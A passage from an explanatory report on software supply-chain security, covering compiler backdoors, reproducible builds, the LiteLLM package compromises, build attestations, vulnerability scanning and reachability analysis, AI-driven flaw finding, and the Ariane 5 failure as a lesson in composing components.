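Thompson then applied the same idea to a backdoor. An attacker changes the compiler so that whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds code that accepts a secret password. The login program's source stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source can see the change. The attacker therefore adds a second change, which makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles its own source. The attacker compiles this version once, installs it, and restores the original source.

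The source code of both the compiler and the login program is now clean. But if a suspicious administrator recompiles the compiler using the infected one, the result is another infected compiler. Recompiling the login program also puts the backdoor back in. Thompson concluded that people cannot trust code that they did not entirely create themselves, and said that an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode could be used for the same attack. He credited the idea to the Air Force review of Multics.

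The trick works only if the infected compiler recognises the programs it targets, and it may stop recognising them if their developers rewrite them heavily. Cox describes a cruder version from 2015, in which criminals posted a modified copy of Xcode, Apple's tool for building iPhone apps, on Chinese file-sharing sites. The copy added malicious code to every app built with it, including at least two widely used ones. It didn't need to reproduce itself because enough developers downloaded it from an unofficial site. Checking it against Apple's signature would have exposed it.

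### Diverse double-compiling

Computer scientist David A. Wheeler published a test for Thompson's attack in 2005 and formally proved it in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. The test, which he called **diverse double-compiling**, needs a second compiler that can compile the suspect compiler's source, preferably one with a different origin.

Call the suspect compiler A, its public source S and the second compiler T. In the simplest case, A's makers say they compiled S with a compiler also built from S to produce A. The tester first compiles S with T to get a new compiler, B1. B1's machine code will differ from A's, because T translates C in its own way. But B1 was built from S, so if A matches S, the two compilers should produce the same output when given the same input.

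The tester then compiles S again, this time with B1, and gets B2. If T(S) means the result of compiling S with T, then

B1 = T(S) and B2 = B1(S).

Finally, the tester compares B2 with A, bit by bit. If A has no hidden additions, two compilers with the same behaviour have translated the same source, so the files must be identical. If A contains Thompson's additions, B2 will lack them because T did not insert them, and the files will differ.

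Wheeler recommends first compiling S with A and checking that the result equals A. This shows whether the compiler produces the same output each time, but it is not enough on its own, because an infected compiler that copies itself exactly will also pass. If A's makers built it with an older version of the compiler, the tester compiles the older version's source with T in the first step, then uses the result to compile S in the second.

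A match proves that A corresponds exactly to S if several assumptions hold. T must translate the source correctly and must not contain a backdoor that affects this source. The compilers must give the same output for the same input, and the source must not rely on behavior that the C language leaves up to each compiler. The computer that runs the test, including the tool that compares the files, must not have been tampered with. T can be slow, and it can even contain a backdoor aimed at some other program. An attacker who expects the test would have to infect both A and T, and repeating the test with several different compilers makes that harder.

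The match does not show that S is harmless, because a backdoor written into the compiler's public source will be in both A and B2. A mismatch does not prove an attack either. When Wheeler first tried the test, on a small C compiler called tcc, the files initially differed because of an ordinary bug in tcc and some stray bytes in its output. He later applied the test to the much larger GCC, with an Intel compiler as T, and the files matched.

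### Rebuilding ordinary programs

The same kind of comparison works for programs other than compilers. A build is **reproducible** if anyone who uses the same source and the specified tools gets the same file, bit for bit. People outside the project can then rebuild the program and compare the result with the published file.

The SolarWinds attack shows why a second build is useful. Intruders put a program on the server where SolarWinds, an American software company, built its network management product, Orion. Whenever the server started to compile Orion, the intruders' program swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor, then put the original back afterwards. SolarWinds signed the results with its genuine key, and up to 18,000 customers installed them in 2020. A build on a clean server would have produced a different file, but customers couldn't make their own build to compare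 because they didn't have Orion's source.

A build may not be reproducible, because build tools often write the current time, the name of the computer or the name of a temporary folder into their output. The order in which a disk lists its files can also change the output. Cox reports that the Go project has removed all such influences from its own tools. A build of Go for a given type of computer now yields the same file whether the build runs on Linux, Windows or a Mac.

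The share of packages that can be rebuilt identically varies widely between systems. In the Reproducible Builds project's tests, more than 90% of Debian packages have come out identical for several years. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) rebuilt about 710,000 packages from snapshots of the Nix package collection dating from 2017 to 2023, and reproduced between 69% and 91% of them, depending on the snapshot. The rate rose over time, and build dates alone explained about 15% of the failures. Benedetti and colleagues (2025) tested 4,000 packages from each of six programming-language registries, including npm, PyPI and Maven. The share that was reproducible ranged from almost none in some registries to all in others. They found that changes to the shared build tools would fix nearly all the failures, without any work by individual maintainers.

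Many of these rates come from tests that build a package twice in a laboratory and compare the two results. A match shows that the package can be reproduced, but these tests don't compare either result with the file that users download. Debian volunteers began rebuilding the distributed files only in late 2024.

Even a perfect score would not have exposed the xz backdoor. Debian builds its packages from release archives, so an independent rebuild would have started from Jia Tan's archive and produced the same backdoored library. Exposing the backdoor required comparing the archive with the repository. A match shows that a file came from a particular set of source files, but someone must still check that reviewers read those same files. A match can also mislead if everyone rebuilds with the same infected compiler, because they all get the same infected program. Rebuilding cannot verify the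 retailer's model, because repeating a training run yields different weights.

### The first LiteLLM compromise

The people who attacked LiteLLM in March 2026 didn't need to hide anything in a build. They uploaded their own packages to PyPI.

They got in through Trivy, Aqua Security's scanner for known software flaws. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*, Aqua had disclosed an earlier breach on 1 March and then replaced its passwords and tokens over several days. Aqua later said that the attackers could have used a still-valid token to steal the new ones. On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. Many projects run Trivy through an automated GitHub task, and Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the group also redirected 75 of the task's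 76 version labels. Projects set to use a specific label could therefore receive different code under the same label.

LiteLLM's build scripts used Trivy as a security check. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* found that the scripts installed the newest version of Trivy every time, with no hash to check it against. A public advisory circulated by Openwall (2026) says that the exploited Trivy exposed an API token and that the attackers then uploaded two new releases of LiteLLM. LiteLLM's own *Security Update* (2026) is more cautious, saying that the team believes the compromise came from Trivy and that a maintainer's PyPI account may have been compromised.

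LiteLLM 1.82.7 appeared on PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. Both contained code that stole passwords, keys and tokens. In 1.82.7, the code ran when a program loaded the affected part of LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 also installed a startup file that Python runs whenever it starts, even for programs that never use LiteLLM. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that researchers at Endor Labs found that the malicious code was not in the GitHub repository. The project's own evidence also suggests that the attackers bypassed the official build and uploaded the packages directly.

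Anyone who installed LiteLLM with pip that morning without specifying an exact version could have received one of the two releases. The project warned that this included people who had never chosen LiteLLM, because agent frameworks and other AI tools depend on it and many accept any recent version. If the retailer's framework was one of these, a routine rebuild of the assistant could have installed the malware even though the retailer's manifest didn't list LiteLLM.

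Users of LiteLLM's official container image were safe because its makers had pinned each dependency to an exact version. Users who stayed on 1.82.6 or earlier, or who installed from the source on GitHub, were also safe. Pinning would not have protected a programmer who updated the pin to the newest version that morning. PyPI publishes a hash for every file it accepts, including the malicious ones, so those files would have passed a check against their published hashes.

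Sources disagree about how long the packages were available. The project says that PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital (2026), which issues security alerts to the English health service, says this happened at 13:38 UTC, about three hours after the upload. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) say in *Security Townhall Updates* that the packages had been deleted by 16:00. The project asks everyone who installed LiteLLM before 16:00 to check, which is the sensible cutoff. The project's public channels were of little help during the attack. FutureSearch, the firm that first reported the malware to PyPI, says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that hundreds of bots flooded the GitHub discussion and that the owner's account closed it as "not planned".

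Afterwards the team checked 20 older Python packages and 20 container images. It downloaded each one, computed its hash, searched it for signs of the malware and compared its contents with the matching version in the repository. All 40 passed. The comparison is fairly easy for Python because a package often consists mostly of source files. A user could have made it on 24 March and found the extra code, but hardly anyone unpacks a package before installing it.

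### Records of the build

Stolen passwords and tokens play a large part in such attacks. The retrospective survey lists 18 compromises or groups of compromises from 2024 and 2025. Phishing was the root cause of five, and another five began with automated GitHub jobs that ran with special privileges on material from outsiders. Theft of long-lived tokens started at least two and contributed to five others. The survey lists a mismatch between source and release as a factor only for xz. But because it focuses on how attackers first got in, it does not show how many of the attacks a comparison with the source would have caught.

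**Trusted publishing** lets a project publish packages without a long-lived upload token. Maintainers tell the registry which repository and automated build job may publish their package. When the job runs, the build service issues a token that identifies the job and expires within minutes, and the registry accepts the upload if the details match. This establishes that the upload came from the approved job, but doesn't verify what the job built.

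A build attestation can partly fill this gap by tying the hash of the finished file to the build service that made it, and usually to the source's repository and version. **SLSA** (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for such records. At its first build level, the producer supplies a record of how the software was built. At the second, a hosted build service creates and signs the record. At the third, the service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key out of reach of the project's build scripts, so a malicious script cannot forge the record. If the service is compromised, as the SolarWinds server was, it can sign a false record.

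The in-toto system can cover the whole sequence of steps. The project's owner signs a plan that names the steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever carries out a step signs a record of the hashes of the files that went in and the files that came out. The user's software then checks that the right people did each step and that the files leaving one step are the ones that entered the next. This exposes a file swapped between steps, but not one that an intruder swapped during a step on the machine that signs the record.

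All these records need signatures, and developers lose signing keys or have them stolen. **Sigstore** lets a developer or a build job prove its identity through an existing account and receive a certificate valid for a few minutes. It also enters the signature in a public log, so the rightful owner can notice unauthorised signatures. A valid signature shows that whoever controlled the account or job at that moment signed the file.

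### The second LiteLLM compromise

After March the LiteLLM team adopted several of these defences. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, it moved its releases to a private repository, used trusted publishing, signed its container images, and restricted publishing to an account tied to one laptop in the office. Even so, on 21 October 2026 its release system built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

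*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) is the team's final account. It replaces earlier updates, in which the team suspected that the attacker had taken tokens from log files. In May an engineer accidentally put the master key to an internal tool in a public repository. The team noticed the mistake quickly and overwrote the file, but never revoked the key. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub token belonging to an owner of the whole organisation. The attacker then used that token to get two engineers' tokens.

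The attacker first tried to change the release system through an ordinary proposal but could not get it approved. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the protection and point the release system at a different repository, so the change no longer needed approval. They started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Earlier that week the team had relaxed the rule about the office laptop to allow more frequent fixes, but Jensen and Wang concede that the attacker could have removed the rule with the owner's token anyway.

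The official source of LiteLLM 1.107.0 on GitHub was clean. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the bad package was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC and that container images, including the one labelled "latest", stayed up until 14:20. As in March, users who had pinned an earlier version were safe.

The attack disproves a claim that Mozilla.ai, which offers a competing library, makes in *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*. It says that with trusted publishing, attackers cannot use a compromised developer account to publish a malicious package. That is true if the account can only upload packages, but not if it can change or start the approved job, because the registry accepts uploads from that job. Keeping a signing key inside the release system adds no protection, since the system signs whatever it builds. LiteLLM has signed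 its releases through Sigstore's short-lived certificates since November, so there is no stored key to steal, but an attacker who controls the official job could still obtain a valid certificate.

The attack did leave one trace in the container image's build records, which listed the source as Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real repository, BerriAI/litellm, which has no hyphen. Software that compared this name with the expected one could have rejected the image, even though its signature was valid. Rebuilding from the official source would also have exposed the malware, but rebuilding from the repository listed in the records would presumably have reproduced it.

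Even the right name may not be enough, because when the owner of a GitHub account renames or deletes it, a stranger may be able to register the old name. Adebayo (2026), in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, reports that npm's version of trusted publishing identified repositories by name rather than by their permanent number. Bloom Security, the company that found the flaw, counted more than 1,500 vulnerable packages. GitHub, which runs npm, released a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom's report. These figures come from Bloom's article about its own research, and most of the vulnerable packages seem to have been little used. Together they had a little over 10 million downloads, less than half of what LiteLLM alone gets in a week by the security firm Socket's estimate.

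## Finding flaws in inherited code

Even if the retailer's list of components is complete and every file on it is genuine, some components may contain flaws. The retailer can look up the flaws that others have already reported. Somebody has to examine the code to find the rest, or to work out whether a reported flaw matters in this program.

### Matching components against a database

A newly reported vulnerability usually receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. Several databases then add details. The US standards agency NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which gives severity scores and lists affected products. The OSV (Open Source Vulnerabilities) database identifies each flaw by registry, package name and affected versions, in a format that programs can read.

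A scanner takes each name and version on the component list and looks for a matching record. Suppose the assistant uses version 2.4 of docreader, an imaginary PyPI package that extracts text from documents. An OSV record shows that a flaw entered docreader in version 2.0 and that version 2.6 fixed it. Version 2.4 falls in that range, so the scanner raises an alert. Cox recommends scanning every day if possible, because new records keep arriving even when the program stays the same.

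Matching a component to a known vulnerability can fail because databases name software differently. *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (2026) explains that the NVD commonly uses its own standard names for products, while OSV uses the names of packages in their registries. A scanner that relies on the NVD therefore has to map each product name to a package. If the mapping is wrong, the scanner may raise an alert about an unrelated package with a similar name or miss the affected one.

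The version range can also be wrong. Reports of a flaw usually give only the version that fixed it, so the NVD tends to mark all earlier versions as vulnerable, according to *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits* (2026). In the example, this would wrongly include docreader 1.0, which came out before the flaw existed. The researchers found inaccurate records for popular projects, including the Linux kernel, and the NVD has since corrected them.

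Patched copies cause another kind of false alarm. Linux distributions such as Debian often add a fix to an old version of a library instead of moving everyone to a new version. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Debian 9, which kept version 1.1.0l of the encryption library OpenSSL but fixed 25 CVEs in it. A scanner that sees only "1.1.0l" could raise an alert for each one.

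These patched libraries also end up inside Python packages. Among the 100,000 most popular packages on PyPI, the team found 1,878 that bundle compiled libraries from elsewhere, and 28% of PyPI depends on those packages directly or indirectly. Packaging tools alter some information at the start of a bundled file but leave its machine code unchanged. The team therefore hashed the machine code and looked up the hash in a database of past Linux packages, which identified the exact patched version the file came from. In a test on 217 files, this method produced no false alerts, while only about a third of the alerts from the best of four existing tools were correct.

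Some CVEs now lack the details that a scanner needs. CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST now adds severity scores and product lists only to those that meet certain criteria. A scanner also has no record to match if nobody has reported a flaw, so a scan with no alerts does not mean that the program has no flaws.

### Whether the program can run the flawed code

An alert means the program contains an affected version of a package, but the program may never use the flawed part. Suppose the flaw in docreader is in unpack, a function that opens compressed archives, and the assistant uses docreader only for plain text. A **call graph** shows which functions can call which others.

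| Function | Calls |
|---|---|
| main (the assistant) | answer_question |
| answer_question (the assistant) | read_text |
| read_text (docreader) | nothing |
| read_archive (docreader) | unpack |
| unpack (docreader, flawed) | nothing |

**Reachability analysis** starts at main, the program's entry point, and follows the calls to answer_question and then to read_text, where the path ends. Nothing on that path calls read_archive, so the assistant never runs unpack, and the retailer can treat the alert as less urgent.

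Later the programmers let customers attach files. Instead of writing a separate call for each file type, they write code that joins "read_" to the file type and has Python look up the function with that name. Looking up a function by name while the program runs is a form of **reflection**. When a customer attaches an archive, the program finds and calls read_archive, which calls unpack. But the name read_archive doesn't appear anywhere in the assistant's code, so the analysis may miss the call and still report unpack as unreachable. Treating every function in docreader as one the new code might call would reveal the path to unpack, but it would also bring back the false alarms about docreader's other functions.

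### How many alerts concern code that can run

The largest measurement comes from *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation* (Mir, Keshani and Proksch, 2023), which examined about 3 million package versions released on Maven Central in the year to September 2022. About 1.1 million of them had a known vulnerability somewhere in their direct or transitive dependencies. The researchers then built call graphs to look for a path from each package to a function that the vulnerability's fix had changed, and found one for only about 1.2% of the 1.1 million.

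Checking the calls also changed which flaws looked most important. A flaw in netty-codec-http, a networking library, was present in the dependencies of 142,177 package versions, but only 90 had a call path to it. A flaw in the XML library dom4j was present in the dependencies of fewer versions, 47,820, but 1,438 had a call path to it. The 1.2% figure may be too low, because the analysis needed the code change that fixed each flaw, and not every flaw report links to one.

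In *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025) gave two scanners accurate component lists for 16 projects written in Python, Rust, Ruby or PHP. The scanners raised 113 alerts. When the researchers checked the alerts by reading the code, they confirmed nine. In one Ruby project, ten alerts concerned the library activesupport. Nearly all of them described attacks over the web, but the project used only a small part of the library and never loaded the vulnerable modules. Discarding alerts about functions that the projects did not use left 42, including all nine confirmed ones.

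Zhou and colleagues also automated the check for 12 Go projects, reducing 121 alerts to 31. They chose Go because its vulnerability database names the flawed functions in a form that a program can read, which most advisories do not. Both samples are small, but as in the Maven study, most of their package-level alerts concerned code that the program did not call.

None of these figures measures how often a tool wrongly reports code as unreachable. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, tested this by running two Python programs. The analysis used call graphs from a tool called Joern. It labelled 123 functions in asciinema as unreachable, but 113 of them ran. In Sublist3r, 19 of 24 such functions ran. Most of the calls missing from Sublist3r's graph came from one place, where the program makes a list of search engines and starts each in turn. A missing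 call makes every function reached only through it look unreachable, and restoring four calls in asciinema's graph made 50 of the 113 functions reachable.

The researchers chose two programs for which Joern's call graph disagreed with a handmade one, so these error rates are not typical of Python programs. But the method can fail badly. Five security warnings in asciinema were about code that the analysis had labelled unreachable, and all five pieces of code ran. The researchers also tried a rule that changes the verdict to "unknown" when the call graph looks incomplete. It corrected 62 of the 113 errors in asciinema, but none of the five involving security warnings.

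### Rice's theorem

Better tools could find many of the missing calls, but no tool can analyse every program perfectly. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no method can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a particular property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The proof applies to a property such as "never reveals a customer's address", because some programs reveal addresses and others don't.

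A similar argument applies to reachability. Suppose a method could always tell whether a program will ever run unpack. For any program P that doesn't use unpack, someone could write a new program that runs P and then unpack. The new program would run unpack only if P finishes, so the method could tell whether any such P finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that for all programs.

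The theorem rules out any single method that gives the right answer for every program. A method can still be right about many programs and answer "unknown" for the rest, or catch every dangerous path but raise some false alarms. People can also prove things about one particular program. In 2009 an Australian team completed a computer-checked proof that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of C and assumed that the compiler and hardware worked correctly.

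The retailer could not realistically do the same for its assistant, mainly because nobody has written a precise specification for most of the libraries it uses. Those libraries also contain far more code than seL4 and change every few weeks.

### Heartbleed and the number of readers

People often trust popular open-source code because they assume many others have read it. The programmer Eric Raymond argued in the 1990s that if enough people look at a program, each bug will be easy for somebody to spot. OpenSSL was a good test of this idea because a large share of the world's websites used it to encrypt their traffic.

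In 2012 a programmer accidentally introduced a flaw into OpenSSL, and it went unnoticed until April 2014, when it became known as Heartbleed. OpenSSL let a browser check that a connection was still open by sending a short message, which the server sent back. The browser also stated the message's length, which OpenSSL did not check. An attacker could send a few bytes and claim to have sent about 64,000. The server would then fill the rest of its reply with whatever was next in its memory, which sometimes included its secret keys.

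Very few people were reading OpenSSL's code at the time, although millions relied on it every day. Cox reports that a handful of volunteers maintained it, with only one full-time developer. The project received about $2,000 a year in donations, and researchers estimated that a security audit costing about $100,000 would have caught the mistake.

Heavy use had not exposed the flaw either, because ordinary browsers state the correct length. Cox's earlier point that wide use is a kind of testing therefore holds for what users normally do, but much less for what an attacker might try. The bug shows that a library's popularity is poor evidence that anyone has examined it carefully. One bug cannot show whether open code is safer than closed code, however, and outside researchers did find this one.

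### What AI models have found

AI models can now review some of the inherited code that people never got round to reading. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

ThreatCluster's *Forrester Anthropic's Mythos and Project Glasswing*, a summary of other coverage, mentions flaws that had gone unnoticed for 16 and 27 years. In a separate analysis of 25 projects, Claude found one that had lasted 21 years, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*. That flaw involved two settings, one that required users to prove their identity with a certificate and another that was supposed to delay that check. If an administrator turned on both, the software accepted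 the combination without warning and skipped the check altogether.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the company's own figures for its open-source scan up to 22 May. The model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of these serious flaws. They found that 1,587 (91%) were real and that 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. The 91% figure covers only flaws that the model rated as serious, so it does not show how many of the others were real.

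By 2 November Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629, or about one in eight. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, is much more critical. It counted 37,966 entries in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, with 217 marked as fixed, 1,654 as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn.

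VulnCheck's comparison makes the results look worse than they are. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude has produced, before anyone has checked it. In October Anthropic said people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, so most of the unfixed entries were not confirmed flaws. VulnCheck also notes that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 CVEs it attributes to Anthropic. The scan is meant to find flaws before attackers do, so a low number is not necessarily a sign of failure.

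The organisations in the project have reported much larger numbers. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that they found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic based this figure on a survey of some of its partners, and outsiders cannot check it.

Other organisations were using AI to find flaws before Glasswing. In 2024, Google's Big Sleep system found a memory flaw in the database program SQLite before the flaw reached an official release, and in August 2025 Google announced a first batch of 20 flaws the system had found in open-source software. The same month, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems searched real open-source projects for flaws that the organisers had planted. By DARPA's count, the systems found 54 planted flaws, more than three-quarters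 of the total, and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not known about.

Planting flaws lets organisers count the ones a system misses, which nobody can do when scanning ordinary code. *ATLANTIS* (2025) describes how one of the competing systems partly remedied the problem of missing calls. The system built a call graph from the code, then added calls it had observed while running the program on many automatically generated inputs.

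AI systems still miss flaws. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. At that rate, models would still miss up to about one in seven flaws in the test, and flaws in unfamiliar code may be harder to find.

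### Who checks the reports and makes the repairs

At first, maintainers knew AI-generated vulnerability reports as a nuisance. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, shows one describing a crash that never happened in a function that did not exist. In early 2026 the curl project stopped paying for vulnerability reports, hoping to remove the incentive to send such reports.

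The reports have since become much better, but they keep coming in large numbers. Stenberg says each one takes hours or days to assess and few include a fix, although the fix is usually quick once somebody has confirmed the problem. He also finds that AI is good at spotting bugs but often wrong about whether they affect security. According to VulnCheck, the curl project decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service for maintainers were not vulnerabilities. Some of those 19 may still have described real bugs. Curl is one of the most closely examined open-source projects, so its results may not apply to others.

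Different people using the same AI tools also tend to find the same flaws. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) quotes Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, calling the project's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because of duplicates. The OpenSSL team now gets about 70 security reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they need more time to write fixes.

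Checking reports before sending them moves much of this work to whoever ran the scan. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. This spares the maintainers from false reports, but they still have to review and release the fixes. Maintainers of large projects named burnout as their greatest concern in a Linux Foundation survey, according to *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026).

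The retailer benefits from a fix only after installing it. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview can write working attacks for known flaws that many users have not yet patched. The retailer therefore has a reason to install fixes quickly, even when a reachability analysis suggests that the assistant doesn't need them. But a retailer that installed every new release immediately could have received the malicious versions of LiteLLM.

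## Why safe parts do not guarantee a safe system

Even if the retailer has installed every fix and no component has a known flaw, the assistant can still fail because of how its parts fit together. A library that has worked for years has handled only the inputs that earlier programs gave it, and a new program may give it different ones.

### Ariane 5

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded about 37 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the fault lay in guidance software reused almost unchanged from the previous rocket, Ariane 4, where it had never caused such a failure.

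The software ran in the inertial reference system, a unit that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. The main computer used these measurements to steer by swivelling the engine nozzles. Part of the unit's software aligned its sensors before launch. On Ariane 4, engineers let this part keep running until about 40 seconds into the flight so that, if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, they could resume it without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

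The alignment software calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit format, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The value stayed within this range on Ariane 4's flight path, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, and the value exceeded 32,767. The conversion failed, so the unit reported an error and shut down its processor, as its specification required.

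The rocket carried a backup unit with identical hardware and software. It had measured the same movements and shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds before the main unit. The main unit then sent diagnostic data, which the rocket's main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the force of the air tore the rocket apart. The inquiry board blamed the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. An identical backup will probably still work if a chip breaks in the main unit, but it contains the same design errors.

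The engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion could cause this kind of error, and had protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the processor's workload, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the horizontal value on Ariane 4. The project partners then agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, so the supplier was not required to test the unit against it.

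A simulation of the whole flight could have revealed the problem. The engineers had planned to include the real guidance units in such simulations, but in 1992 they decided to use software models of the units instead, partly because they considered the units fully tested. The inquiry board accepted their technical arguments but thought it risky to assume that separate tests, or earlier flights on Ariane 4, had shown that the units would work on Ariane 5. When investigators later ran the real software with the actual flight path, it failed in the same way.

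The guidance unit met the requirements its supplier had received, and its unprotected conversion was harmless on Ariane 4. One could argue that the unit was never safe, because an unprotected conversion is a flaw on any rocket, and the board itself spoke of design errors in the software. But an inspector could have recognised the danger only by knowing which rocket would carry the unit.

### Assumptions and guarantees

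Engineers can make such conditions explicit with **assume-guarantee reasoning**. For each component, they write down an assumption A about its surroundings and a guarantee G that holds as long as A is true. For the guidance unit, A would have included "the horizontal value stays between −32,768 and 32,767", and G would have been "the unit sends correct flight data". Engineers can rely on the whole system only after they have shown that each assumption holds, which they call discharging it. Ariane 4's flight path kept the horizontal value within that range, but nobody checked whether Ariane 5's would.

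The retailer could apply the method to two parts of its refund system, a calculator that adds up the prices of returned items and a program that pays the customer.

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Refund calculator | An order has at most 100 items, each costing at most £200 | The refund is correct and is at most £20,000 |
| Payment program | The refund is at most £32,767 | The customer receives exactly the calculated amount |

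The calculator's guarantee discharges the payment program's assumption, because £20,000 is less than £32,767. The calculator's own assumption has to be discharged from outside, for example by a web shop that rejects larger orders. If E stands for the web shop's limits, the argument is

E ⇒ A<sub>1</sub>, A<sub>1</sub> ⇒ G<sub>1</sub>, G<sub>1</sub> ⇒ A<sub>2</sub>, A<sub>2</sub> ⇒ G<sub>2</sub>,

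where the arrow means "implies". Whenever the limits hold, customers receive the correct refund.

Later the retailer starts selling to businesses and raises the limit to 500 items. A refund can now reach £100,000, and the payment program may fail even though nobody has changed it or the calculator. To prevent this, whoever raised the limit would have needed to know that the payment program indirectly relied on it.

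This argument covers dependence in one direction, but two components often rely on each other, so that each one's guarantee is the other's assumption. The reasoning is then circular and can go wrong. Suppose each of two programs is guaranteed to send a message eventually, provided the other one does. If neither ever sends anything, both guarantees still hold because neither assumption was true, so the guarantees together don't ensure that any message is sent.

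In 1993 Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport published conditions under which circular reasoning is valid. Roughly, it works for safety properties, which state that something bad never happens. Suppose each of two programs is guaranteed never to send a corrupt message unless it has already received one from the other. Neither can be the first to send a corrupt message, so neither ever will. The word "already" is essential because if the guarantee allowed each program to fail at the same moment as the other, both could fail together without breaking it.

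The method covers only assumptions that somebody has written down. After the Ariane accident, the inquiry board recommended a review of all flight software to identify its implicit assumptions about the values it would receive. The retailer would struggle to do this for its assistant, because most of the assistant's libraries have no precise specification. Even writing a useful guarantee for the language model is hard, because a guarantee such as "answers correctly if the retrieved passage is relevant" is vague and sometimes false.

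### Properties that disappear in combination

A statement that is precise and true of each part may not hold for the parts together. Suppose a system holds a secret bit s and picks another bit k at random. One component outputs s XOR k, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ, and another outputs k. Neither output alone reveals anything about s, but anyone who sees both can compute it.

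| s | k | s XOR k |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who sees only one of the outputs learns nothing about s, because k has no connection with s, and s XOR k is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever s is. But anyone who sees both can work out the secret. If both outputs are 1, for example, only the row with s = 0 fits. An auditor who examined each component separately would correctly report that no one could learn anything about s from its output.

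By the 1980s, security researchers had encountered a harder version of this problem. **Noninterference** means that what ordinary users of a system can see does not depend on what users with access to secrets do. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) showed that two systems can each have a form of this property while the system formed by connecting them does not. It also proposed a stricter property, restrictiveness, which the combined system has if both parts have it.

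John McLean's more general 1994 theory helps explain why secrecy behaves differently from the safety properties in Abadi and Lamport's rule. An engineer can check that a program never sends a corrupt message by looking at each possible run separately. To check for a leak, the engineer has to compare runs, because a secret stays hidden only if some other run, with a different secret, would have looked the same to the observer. In the table, an observer who sees that s XOR k is 1 cannot tell the second row from the third. If the observer also sees k, only one of those rows remains possible. Connecting two systems can also rule out runs that used to keep a secret hidden. McLean's theory lets engineers work out which secrecy properties still hold when systems are connected in particular ways.

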